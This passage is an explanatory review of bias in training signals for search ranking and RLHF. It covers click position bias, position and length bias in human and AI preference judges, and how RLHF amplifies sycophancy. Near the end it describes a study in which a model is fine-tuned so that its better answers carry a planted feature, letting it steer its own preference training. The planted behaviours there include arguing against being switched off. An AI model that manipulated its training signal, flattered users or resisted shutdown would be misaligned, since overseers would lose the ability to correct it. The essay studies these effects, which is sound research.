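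If users and experts do want different things, a correction could work as intended and still fail the Baidu test. It would recover what users would click on if they noticed every result, but the experts would give those results mediocre grades. The better click predictions are consistent with this, although a model can also predict clicks well without separating attention from relevance. Hager and colleagues recommend testing corrections on the quantities they are meant to estimate. The favourable live test came close to this, because interleaving lets users choose between the rankers. The Baidu experiments had no live users, so nobody knows whether Baidu's users would have preferred the corrected rankings.

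### Correcting old logs or changing the page

An engineer who controls a search engine can avoid some of these difficulties by training the ranking model while the engine runs. Counterfactual methods such as IPS use an existing log to estimate what would have happened under another ranking. Online methods alter the rankings slightly and update the model after every search. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared the two approaches in simulations on the Yahoo data.

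Their online method, pairwise differentiable gradient descent, draws each ranking at random, with better-scoring documents more likely to come first. It then infers that a clicked document is better than the unclicked ones above it and the first unclicked one below it. To offset position bias, it gives each such preference a weight based on the ranking $R$ that the user saw and the ranking $R^*$ with the two documents swapped:

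$$\rho = \frac{P(R^*)}{P(R) + P(R^*)}$$

The preference gets a weight of 1/4 if the model was three times as likely to show $R$ as $R^*$, and 3/4 if it was a third as likely. Preferences that match the model's usual order therefore count for less, and the method doesn't require an estimate of how many people examine each rank.

The counterfactual methods were given the exact examination probabilities, which no engineer has in practice. With moderate position bias, few mistaken clicks and every document visible, the IPS method that optimised DCG performed better than the online method. When users could see only the top ten results, the online method did better under every kind of click behaviour. The IPS methods did not correct for documents outside the top ten, and the policy-aware correction for that problem came later. The online method also did better throughout when position bias was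 severe, with users examining the tenth result 1 per cent of the time.

The most worrying result came from users who clicked almost at random, clicking on 40 per cent of the worst documents they examined and 60 per cent of the best. The IPS rankers became worse than the search engine that had produced the log, and with all documents visible they had still not caught up after a million searches. Joachims and colleagues had found IPS robust to mistaken clicks, but their simulated users always clicked on relevant documents they examined. Click rates for relevant and irrelevant documents therefore differed by at least 70 percentage points, compared with 20 or less here. When the difference is this small, a few heavily weighted clicks from far down the list can outweigh the real signal. Hiding everything below tenth place helped one IPS method here because it removed the largest weights.

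Online learning experiments on users, and in the simulation they at first saw worse results than the old engine would have given them. The online method overtook the old engine within 1,000 searches when users clicked perfectly and within 21,000 when they clicked almost at random. Those periods are short, but the old engine had learned from 1 per cent of the available grades, and a mature commercial engine would be harder to overtake. The online method also needed at least as much data as the counterfactual methods to reach the same quality, which surprised the researchers.

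Jagerman and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the engine adopts the latest IPS ranker every 200,000 searches and collects new clicks with it. This helped a great deal when only ten results were visible and clicks were reliable, because documents that had been off the page could then appear. When clicks were nearly random, it made results worse, because the engine used each poor ranker to collect the data for the next one.

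### Limiting how far a new ranker may move

One safeguard is to let a new ranker depart from the old one only as far as the data justify. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke developed this idea in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023). Let $\rho_0(d)$ be the share of users' attention that document $d$ received under the logging policy, and $\rho(d)$ the share it would receive under a new ranker $\pi$. In simplified form, for a single query, training maximises

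$$\hat{U}(\pi) \;-\; \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \frac{\rho(d)^2}{\rho_0(d)}}$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the IPS estimate of the new ranker's quality, $N$ is the number of logged searches and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The sum is smallest, at 1, when the new ranker distributes attention exactly as the old one did. It grows quickly when the new ranker promotes documents that few people saw, which are the documents whose IPS estimates are least reliable.

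Suppose two documents received 90 and 10 per cent of the attention. A new ranker that gives them 80 and 20 per cent has a sum of $0.64/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 = 1.11$, so its penalty is about 5 per cent larger than for no change. Reversing the original shares gives $0.01/0.9 + 0.81/0.1 = 8.11$, which makes the penalty 2.8 times as large as for no change. Training will therefore choose the reversal only if its estimated improvement is large enough to outweigh the extra penalty. With a hundred times as many searches, every penalty falls to a tenth, so the new ranker can differ more from the original.

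In simulations, the method avoided the early period when ordinary IPS performs badly for lack of data, and it still reached high performance once the log was large. It protects users against chance errors from a small log, but much less against a wrong model of how people click, because that error stays the same as $N$ grows while the penalty shrinks towards zero. A penalty of this kind would probably have done little for the pointwise IPS cross-encoder trained on Baidu's log, which still ranked worse than random order after processing 512 million documents in training.

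## Which biases do preference labels carry?

Comparing two answers avoids some of the problems with clicks. The annotator sees both answers and has instructions to read them, so she won't miss a good answer because it was ranked tenth. But the answers still have to appear in some order, and she may favour one side of the screen or the answer she read last. She may also have content biases, and another annotator, or the same one when tired, might choose differently.

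### Side effects in people

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured effect, among programmers at work. Its code editor extension shows two suggested completions from different language models, one above the other. Users press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing if they want neither. Over three months, 1,642 users accepted 11,604 completions. The extension randomised the order, so the code in the two positions was equally good on average, but users took the top completion 86 per cent of the time.

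Some users may have accepted the top completion out of habit, because Tab is the easier keystroke. Chi and colleagues think this unlikely, because people took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one. But a programmer could spend those six seconds reading only the top completion and accept it as good enough. Users would then examine the top completion more often than the bottom one, as they do with search results, and we cannot tell from the votes alone how often this happened.

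Paid annotators show much weaker effects. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave each pair of answers to three to five people, who said which was better and by how much. Their average vote favoured Response 2 in 41.6 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 per cent, and the rest were ties. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where a small bias is most likely to change the decision. The annotators may have remembered the second answer better, but the researchers could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second answers.

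Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 more comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is). The average was −0.003, which they interpreted as low position bias, but small preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. The average was −0.13 for code, favouring the first answer, and between 0.02 and 0.04 for everything else, favouring the second. The average for code is about six times its standard error from zero, so the preference is unlikely to be chance, but it could again reflect which models supplied the first answers.

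Showing people the same pair in both orders removes this doubt. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the options reversed. People gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Some of the changed verdicts must have come from ordinary inconsistency, so order decided fewer than one choice in ten.

The difference between the annotators and the programmers probably has more to do with the task than with the people. Both HelpSteer projects required annotators to justify their choices in writing, while the programmers wanted to continue coding.

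### Side effects in AI judges

GPT-4 labelled the public preference datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar, and such AI judges can be biased by the order in which they see the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that this bias was more noticeable on open questions, such as writing tasks, and almost disappeared when one of the models being compared was much better than the other.

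*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce examples for training a judge of creative writing. Claude scored 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders and gave the first answer the higher score around 60 per cent of the time, compared with the half expected from a judge with no position bias. Jia and colleagues kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude's scores matched the recorded preference in both orders.

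The order of the answers still affects later AI judges. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges chose the first answer 61 to 66 per cent of the time, and reversing the order changed 30 to 36 per cent of their decisive verdicts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order decided a median of 40 per cent of choices, with a range from 8 to 84 per cent. The models in *PerSo* (2026), which compared two persuaders, were less affected by order. Twelve of the fifteen chose the first option between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, and the other three favoured the second.

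A judge's lean towards the first or second option can also depend on the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model compare political statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts in each of two studies. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4 per cent, so most of the changes came from the order. The model leaned slightly towards the second statement in one study and hardly at all in the other, so an engineer cannot assume that a lean measured on one task holds for the next.

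Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, varied where the preferred answer appeared. These are the results for one of their four preference datasets:

| Judge | Correct when the preferred answer is first | Correct when it is second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b (Llama 3.3 trained to reason) | 61% | 72% |
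| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% |

They conclude that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, prefer later options. The two Llama-based models fit this pattern. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favours the second answer more than any other model in the table, so reasoning cannot fully explain the preference.

Being good at the task does not prevent the bias either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a machine-learning research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw, shown in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92 per cent of the time. So it could find the flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed version in the other.

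### What randomising the sides achieves

The Bradley-Terry model leaves out the side an answer is on. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the same answer could in principle be worth more to people on the left than on the right, but that researchers usually assume it isn't. Relaxing the assumption takes one extra term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + b\,z\big)$$

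Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, $b$ is the pull of the left side, and $z$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Suppose A is better by 0.5 and the pull is 1.0. An engineer who ignores the side would reach these conclusions:

| Where A appears | How often annotators choose A | Estimated gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 82% | 1.50 |
| Always on the right | 38% | −0.50 |
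| On a random side | 60% | 0.40 |
| No side effect at all | 62% | 0.50 |

When A is always on the right, the better answer looks worse. Randomising the sides ranks the answers correctly, but the estimated gap is still a fifth too small because some choices depended on the side rather than on quality. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts has the same effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes this effect as compression towards one half. If a judge always picked the first text, its averaged verdict would be exactly one half for every pair.

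The size of the gap matters in RLHF, where shrinking every gap by the same proportion would act like a stronger KL penalty. But the pull varies between kinds of task, so it shrinks some gaps more than others. If it were 3.0 on creative writing, the same true gap of 0.5 would come out as 0.09, and the reward model would learn to give quality little weight there.

An engineer can recover the true quality gap by recording which side each answer was on and including $b$ in the fit. In the example, 82 per cent corresponds to a difference of 1.5 in favour of A, and 38 per cent to a difference of −0.5. The average of the two is the quality gap, 0.5, and half the distance between them is the pull, 1.0. This method works only if A has appeared on both sides, just as separating relevance from visibility requires documents to appear at more than one rank.

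Chi and colleagues knew which completion was on top but did not include a term for position in their Bradley-Terry fit. Their best and worst models' scores differed by 0.22. If every user had felt the same pull towards the top, the top completion's 86 per cent share of votes would imply a pull of about 1.8, and the true difference between the models would be about twice as large, at 0.45. Adding the term would correct the scale, but with a pull that strong, each vote gives only about half as much information for comparing models, so they would need about twice as many votes to reach the same precision as without the pull.

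The term also assumes that the pull adds to the quality difference, which it may not. Suppose one annotator in five always picks the left answer without reading, and the rest have no side preference. Annotators then choose A 70 per cent of the time on the left and 50 per cent on the right. Including the side term gives a gap of 0.41, barely better than the 0.40 from ignoring the side. Finding the annotators who aren't reading would help more.

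When the judge is a model still in training, engineers can discourage position bias directly. Jia and colleagues give a correct verdict less weight if it favours the position the judge has been choosing too often. If the judge picks the first answer in 60 of the 100 comparisons in a batch, a correct choice of the first answer counts 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct choice of the second counts 1.2 times as much.

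### Why content bias survives

Now suppose B is the better answer by 0.3, but A is longer, and the annotators' preference for length adds 0.8 in A's favour. The annotators then act as if A were better by 0.5, so they choose it 82 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 38 per cent when it is on the right, as before. Fitting the side term again gives a gap of 0.5 in A's favour, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

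Swapping the sides on which two answers appear shows whether annotators favour one side. Annotators who prefer longer answers tend to favour the longer one on either side, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of length. To measure that effect, the engineer has to compare answers that differ in length but not in quality, or find other evidence of their quality.

#### Length

Chi and colleagues estimated the effect of length by adding the difference in length between the two completions to their statistical model. Longer completions had an advantage, with a coefficient of 0.21 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.32). If two models are equally strong and their completions differ by one unit on the normalised length scale, the longer completion has about a 55 per cent chance of winning. The broad ranking of models stayed almost the same after they controlled for length and delay.

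This figure is an association and may not be a bias. A longer completion can save more typing, and the fit accounts for each model's overall quality but not for the quality of each completion. The fit also gave slower models a disadvantage of 0.17 (with an interval that reaches zero), although the extension waited for both completions and showed them together, so users could not have seen which one was late. If that disadvantage is real, delay must be correlated with some other difference between the completions, and the same could be true of length.

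AI judges also vary widely in how often they prefer the longer answer. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, when a judge gave two answers almost equal scores, the longer one won 55 per cent of the time with judges from the Qwen family and 81 per cent with a small Gemma model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7 per cent of about 149,000 comparisons made by AI judges. Some of those comparisons were between answers of very different quality, so this figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

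#### Formatting and tone

Tone and formatting are hard to separate from other features of an answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of work-related questions, which tend to get formal answers. If only those questions get formal answers, the labels cannot show how people would react to formal answers to other questions. They also note that the best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story. A single penalty on length or formality could therefore correct a bias on some prompts and create one on others.

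Whether a preference for some format counts as a bias also depends on what the annotators were told. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had instructions to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, so a preference for well-commented code is part of what the labels were meant to capture. Formatting can also become linked to the labels by accident. Wang and colleagues mention that in RewardBench, a test for reward models, the correct answers to mathematics problems appeared in a box and the incorrect ones after a heading. A reward model could pass such a test by scoring boxed answers higher.

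A confident tone may persuade people that a wrong answer is right. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested a similar effect on AI judges by adding statements that gave wrong answers false authority. The judges' average accuracy on factual questions fell by 11 to 17 percentage points, depending on the subject. On preference datasets it hardly changed, and on one of them it rose by 8 points. The researchers suggest that the claim of expertise may have prompted the judges to check more carefully.

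#### Agreement

The best-known evidence that people favour agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data in 2023. They found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). One source of sycophancy is therefore present in the human judgements before any training.

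Users are often right, so preferring an answer that agrees with them is a bias only when that answer is false or less well reasoned than the alternative. An annotator who shares the user's mistake cannot recognise these cases, so asking her to be more careful will not help much.

AI judges can be swayed by claims about what most people prefer. When Wang, Lou and colleagues added a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73 to 37 per cent, and Llama 3.3's fell from 75 to 19 per cent. The same kind of claim made little difference on questions about history and psychology. Replacing human annotators with AI judges may therefore replace one kind of deference with another, especially on questions without a checkable answer.

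### Who gives the labels

Different people also want different things from an answer, and this causes more trouble when they write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot used by both medical experts and lay people. The experts ask about specialised topics and prefer answers full of jargon. Their labels are accurate, but a reward model trained on them may learn to favour jargon for everyone who asks a specialised question, including a patient who has just received a diagnosis.

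Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the link between who the annotators are and which prompts they get. Annotators still differ in their preferences. If the dataset records who gave each label, and each group of annotators has judged enough answers of every kind, researchers can estimate each group's preferences separately instead of averaging them.

Labels can also differ because of how companies organise the work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those hired through another company, Translated, gave hedged judgements more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that Translated's annotators had easier prompts, taken from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation fits all of their data. Scale AI's annotators had given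 hedged judgements in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the code prompts came from the same older collection but led to strong judgements.

### Filtering by agreement

The usual way to handle unreliable labels is to ask several people and keep the cases where they agree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They then dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and the 22 per cent that were near-ties, with averages that rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.49 in the raw data. It rose to 0.84 after they removed the outlying judgements and the pairs with wide differences, and to 0.88 after they also removed the near-ties.

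Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding the people who disagree always makes the rest agree more. Discarding them removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove a minority with a real preference. If five people give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, keeping the three most similar leaves 2, 2 and 1, and the recorded label is a clear win for the second answer even though two of the five clearly preferred the first.

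Keeping only the labels that annotators agree on can strengthen a bias they share. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good, and each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the longer one. If three annotators judge each pair independently and the engineer keeps only unanimous verdicts, the longer answer wins 77 per cent of the remaining pairs ($0.6^3 = 0.216$ against $0.4^3 = 0.064$). High agreement shows that the annotators responded to the same feature of the answers, which may not have been quality.

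### The annotator's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this concern to working conditions, suggesting that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Someone in this state would favour a soothing answer to a question about grief or loneliness, even if another answer gave better advice.

Their paper, dated 30 September 2026, proposes a hypothesis and a plan to test it but contains no data from annotators. The evidence they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot answers, and may see distressing prompts while doing so, but there is little public evidence about either.

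If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the soothing answer by $\delta$, the recorded preference for that answer rises by $f\delta$. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from people under strain and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, so the recorded preference rises by 3 points.

Measuring how often annotators agree would not reveal this bias, and could even make the data look better. Suppose two answers are equally good, so two rested annotators agree on the winner half the time. If strain gives each annotator a 65 per cent chance of choosing the soothing answer, their agreement rises to 54.5 per cent.

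Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it appears. If annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, a thousand annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration and say that nobody has measured the correlation directly among RLHF annotators.

The most direct test would follow individual annotators and check whether their preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. This requires each annotator's work history, which companies rarely release. Outsiders can instead test whether chatbots are especially soothing on prompts about distress but neutral elsewhere. A positive result would be weaker evidence, because a company might have trained its chatbot to do this on purpose.

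## How does a small bias in labels grow during training?

A small preference in the labels, such as one for answers that agree with the user, can become a large one in the model's behaviour, because RLHF pushes the model towards high-scoring answers much harder than the annotators' own choices would. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy.

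They consider prompts that convey a false belief, either openly ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the framing of a question. Let $A(x,y)=1$ if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A model's sycophancy is its average probability of endorsing the belief across these prompts. This excludes mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user.

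### From reward to behaviour

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that the ideal RLHF-trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective changes with $\pi(y)$ at the rate $r(y) - \beta\big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\big)$. At the best solution, this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would increase the objective. So $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives the exponential form.

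Let $t = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation and $\pi_t$ the model trained at that strength. The factor for each answer is then $e^{tr}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{tr}]$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over answers from the starting model. Now take any behaviour $g$ that an answer may or may not show. Its frequency after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{tr}]/Z$, and subtracting its frequency before training gives

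$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{tr}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{tr}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{tr}\big)}{Z}$$

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's answers, regardless of why answers with that behaviour score well.

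The result is simpler for agreement, because an answer either agrees or corrects. Suppose the starting model agrees with probability $p$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{tr}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement, $p/(1-p)$, by $m_1/m_0$.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1+tr$, and the change in the probability of agreement is approximately

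$$t\;p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If this gap is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy. When the starting model almost always corrects the user, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

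Strong optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers score higher on average, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent score 3. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreement rises to 49 per cent at strength 1 but falls to 9.5 per cent at strength 3, because the few high-scoring corrections then carry more weight. Rare flattery with very high scores could likewise increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

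### From comparisons to reward

The reward gap comes from the comparisons that annotators made. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her, can directly raise the scores of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that annotators prefer the first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure annotators' bias by averaging these log-odds over mixed pairs:

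$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a random correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of mixed pairs, and the starting model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time. The reward gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Training at strength $t$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.55/0.45)^t$:

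| Strength | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training | Weak-optimisation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% | 72% |

If verdicts would otherwise split evenly, a bias that changes the verdict in one in twenty comparisons can make a model endorse a false belief most of the time.

The example assumes that every mixed pair splits 55 to 45, that the reward model learns this split exactly, and that training reaches the ideal solution. The first assumption implies that agreement alone determines the score, but the multipliers stay the same if quality varies within each group, as long as the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from the shift of 0.2. But if raters also reward accuracy, corrections score higher and the gap may shrink or reverse.

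Strengths of 5 and 10 are not extreme. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that engineers typically set the KL penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which means strengths of 10 to 100. If 80 per cent of people prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, then at strength 10 the ideal trained model gives that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Actual training may stop well short of that ideal.

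This amplification also helps make RLHF useful. Annotators disagree 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If most annotators prefer the correct answer, amplifying the majority's choice removes individual mistakes, but it also amplifies any bias the annotators share. In the illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain among annotators raises the recorded preference for soothing answers by 3 points. If that preference rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the starting model gives soothing answers 30 per cent of the time, training at strength 10 raises the share of soothing answers to 59 per cent.

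Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, so that engineers can control how much training exaggerates a preference separately from how closely the model follows its starting point. At one setting, a 55 per cent preference would stay close to 55 per cent. They got the best results between this setting and standard training, because quality suffered when they allowed too much variety. Their method can slow the growth of a bias, but it doesn't remove the bias from the labels.

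Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared false beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when chatbot users rate the answers they receive. They did not test this, although OpenAI blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. Including prompts from both sides of a political debate would not remove the bias, because raters could favour agreement with whichever side the user takes.

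### When most raters favour agreement but the reward does not

The size of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers that agree with the user are pleasant and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are appalling and win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of their comparisons with corrections. But the pleasant ones score only 0.4 above a correction and the appalling ones score 4.6 below it, so the average agreeing answer scores about 0.1 less than a correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can score less on average even when they win nearly all comparisons.

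The low average does little to prevent agreement from rising in this example, because training soon eliminates the appalling answers and the pleasant ones still score above the corrections. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreement falls only at very low strengths, and it rises to 37 per cent at strength 1 and about 75 per cent at strength 5.

A different problem arises when no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices, for instance because their preferences are circular. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction. They also prove that a positive $B$ guarantees a positive gap if the reward model's predicted win rates are accurate enough. In the 55 per cent example, if all win rates lie between 20 and 80 per cent, this guarantee requires the predictions for mixed pairs to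 be off by less than about 3 percentage points on average. Real reward models may not be that accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on answers designed to isolate particular biases, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. Some of the growth in bias may therefore happen before the language model is trained.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

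To find out how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which other researchers had added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but says she is not sure. In others, she challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate and to correct her. They then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

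On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward score than answers that corrected the user. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

Next they checked whether this tilt predicts what optimisation does. They used best-of-N selection, which draws $N$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If an answer scores at least as high as a fraction $U$ of the model's answers, this procedure multiplies its probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With $N=16$, the factor is 16 for the very best answers and about 0.0005 for a median one. The change in any behaviour is again a covariance, this time with $U^{N-1}$:

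$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Unlike the formula for RLHF, this one describes the actual procedure exactly, apart from ties.

Shapira and colleagues grouped the prompts by the direction of the tilt and sampled new answers from a different language model, without instructing it to agree or correct. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is evidence that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. But they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers, so the test could not show where the tilt came from. They also did not measure $B$ in the human data used to train these reward models, so only the theory connects the annotators' bias to the scores.

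They also found that the second language model was more sycophantic after further training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is consistent with the theory, but they compared only one pair of models.

The instructions to agree with the user may also have made the answers warmer or more confident. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap could reflect style. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

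Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they did not test it. They also argue that their results support replacing human judgements with explicit rules or oversight by models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In that study, Google's Gemma models labelled comparisons according to the written principles for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

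### When the model supplies the answers

A behaviour can also grow when the raters have no preference for it. In standard RLHF, annotators compare answers from the model engineers are about to train. If that model's better answers share some irrelevant feature, annotators will choose the feature along with the quality, and their labels will not show which they wanted. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model to demonstrate this.

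Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Half were accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI", whatever the question. The other half were unhelpful and harmful and did not mention it. Further training data taught the model to mention "AI" mainly when the prompt contained "can you". The researchers then generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

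In 41.2 per cent of the pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. The word was also more common in the answers that people preferred. Twenty people recruited online each chose the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05 per cent of the 993 usable cases only the best answer contained "AI", and in 1.31 per cent only the worst did.

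A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77 per cent of pairs with otherwise similar content. On a general set of prompts, the language model used the word in 19 per cent of its answers before training and in nearly all of them after training with either PPO or DPO. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's judgement, so an engineer who tracked only quality would have missed the problem. Best-of-N selection also amplified nine other planted behaviours, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and arguments against switching the model off.

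Using a reward model without the bias did not help. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models that other researchers had trained on separate data. All four scored answers lower for mentioning "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, yet selecting answers by their scores still made the word more common. Skywork-Reward, for example, gave matched answers an average of 3.2 with the word and 7.7 without it. Among the altered model's own answers, the averages were −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without it, because the answers without it were so much worse. The covariance theorem predicts this, since selection makes a feature more common when it goes with higher scores in the model's own output.

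The researchers then varied how strongly the word "AI" was linked to quality. When answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 answers raised their share from 11 to 33 per cent. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the share did not rise. The effect also occurred without the trigger phrase. With a model trained to link the word with quality on all prompts, the share rose from 45 to 97 per cent.

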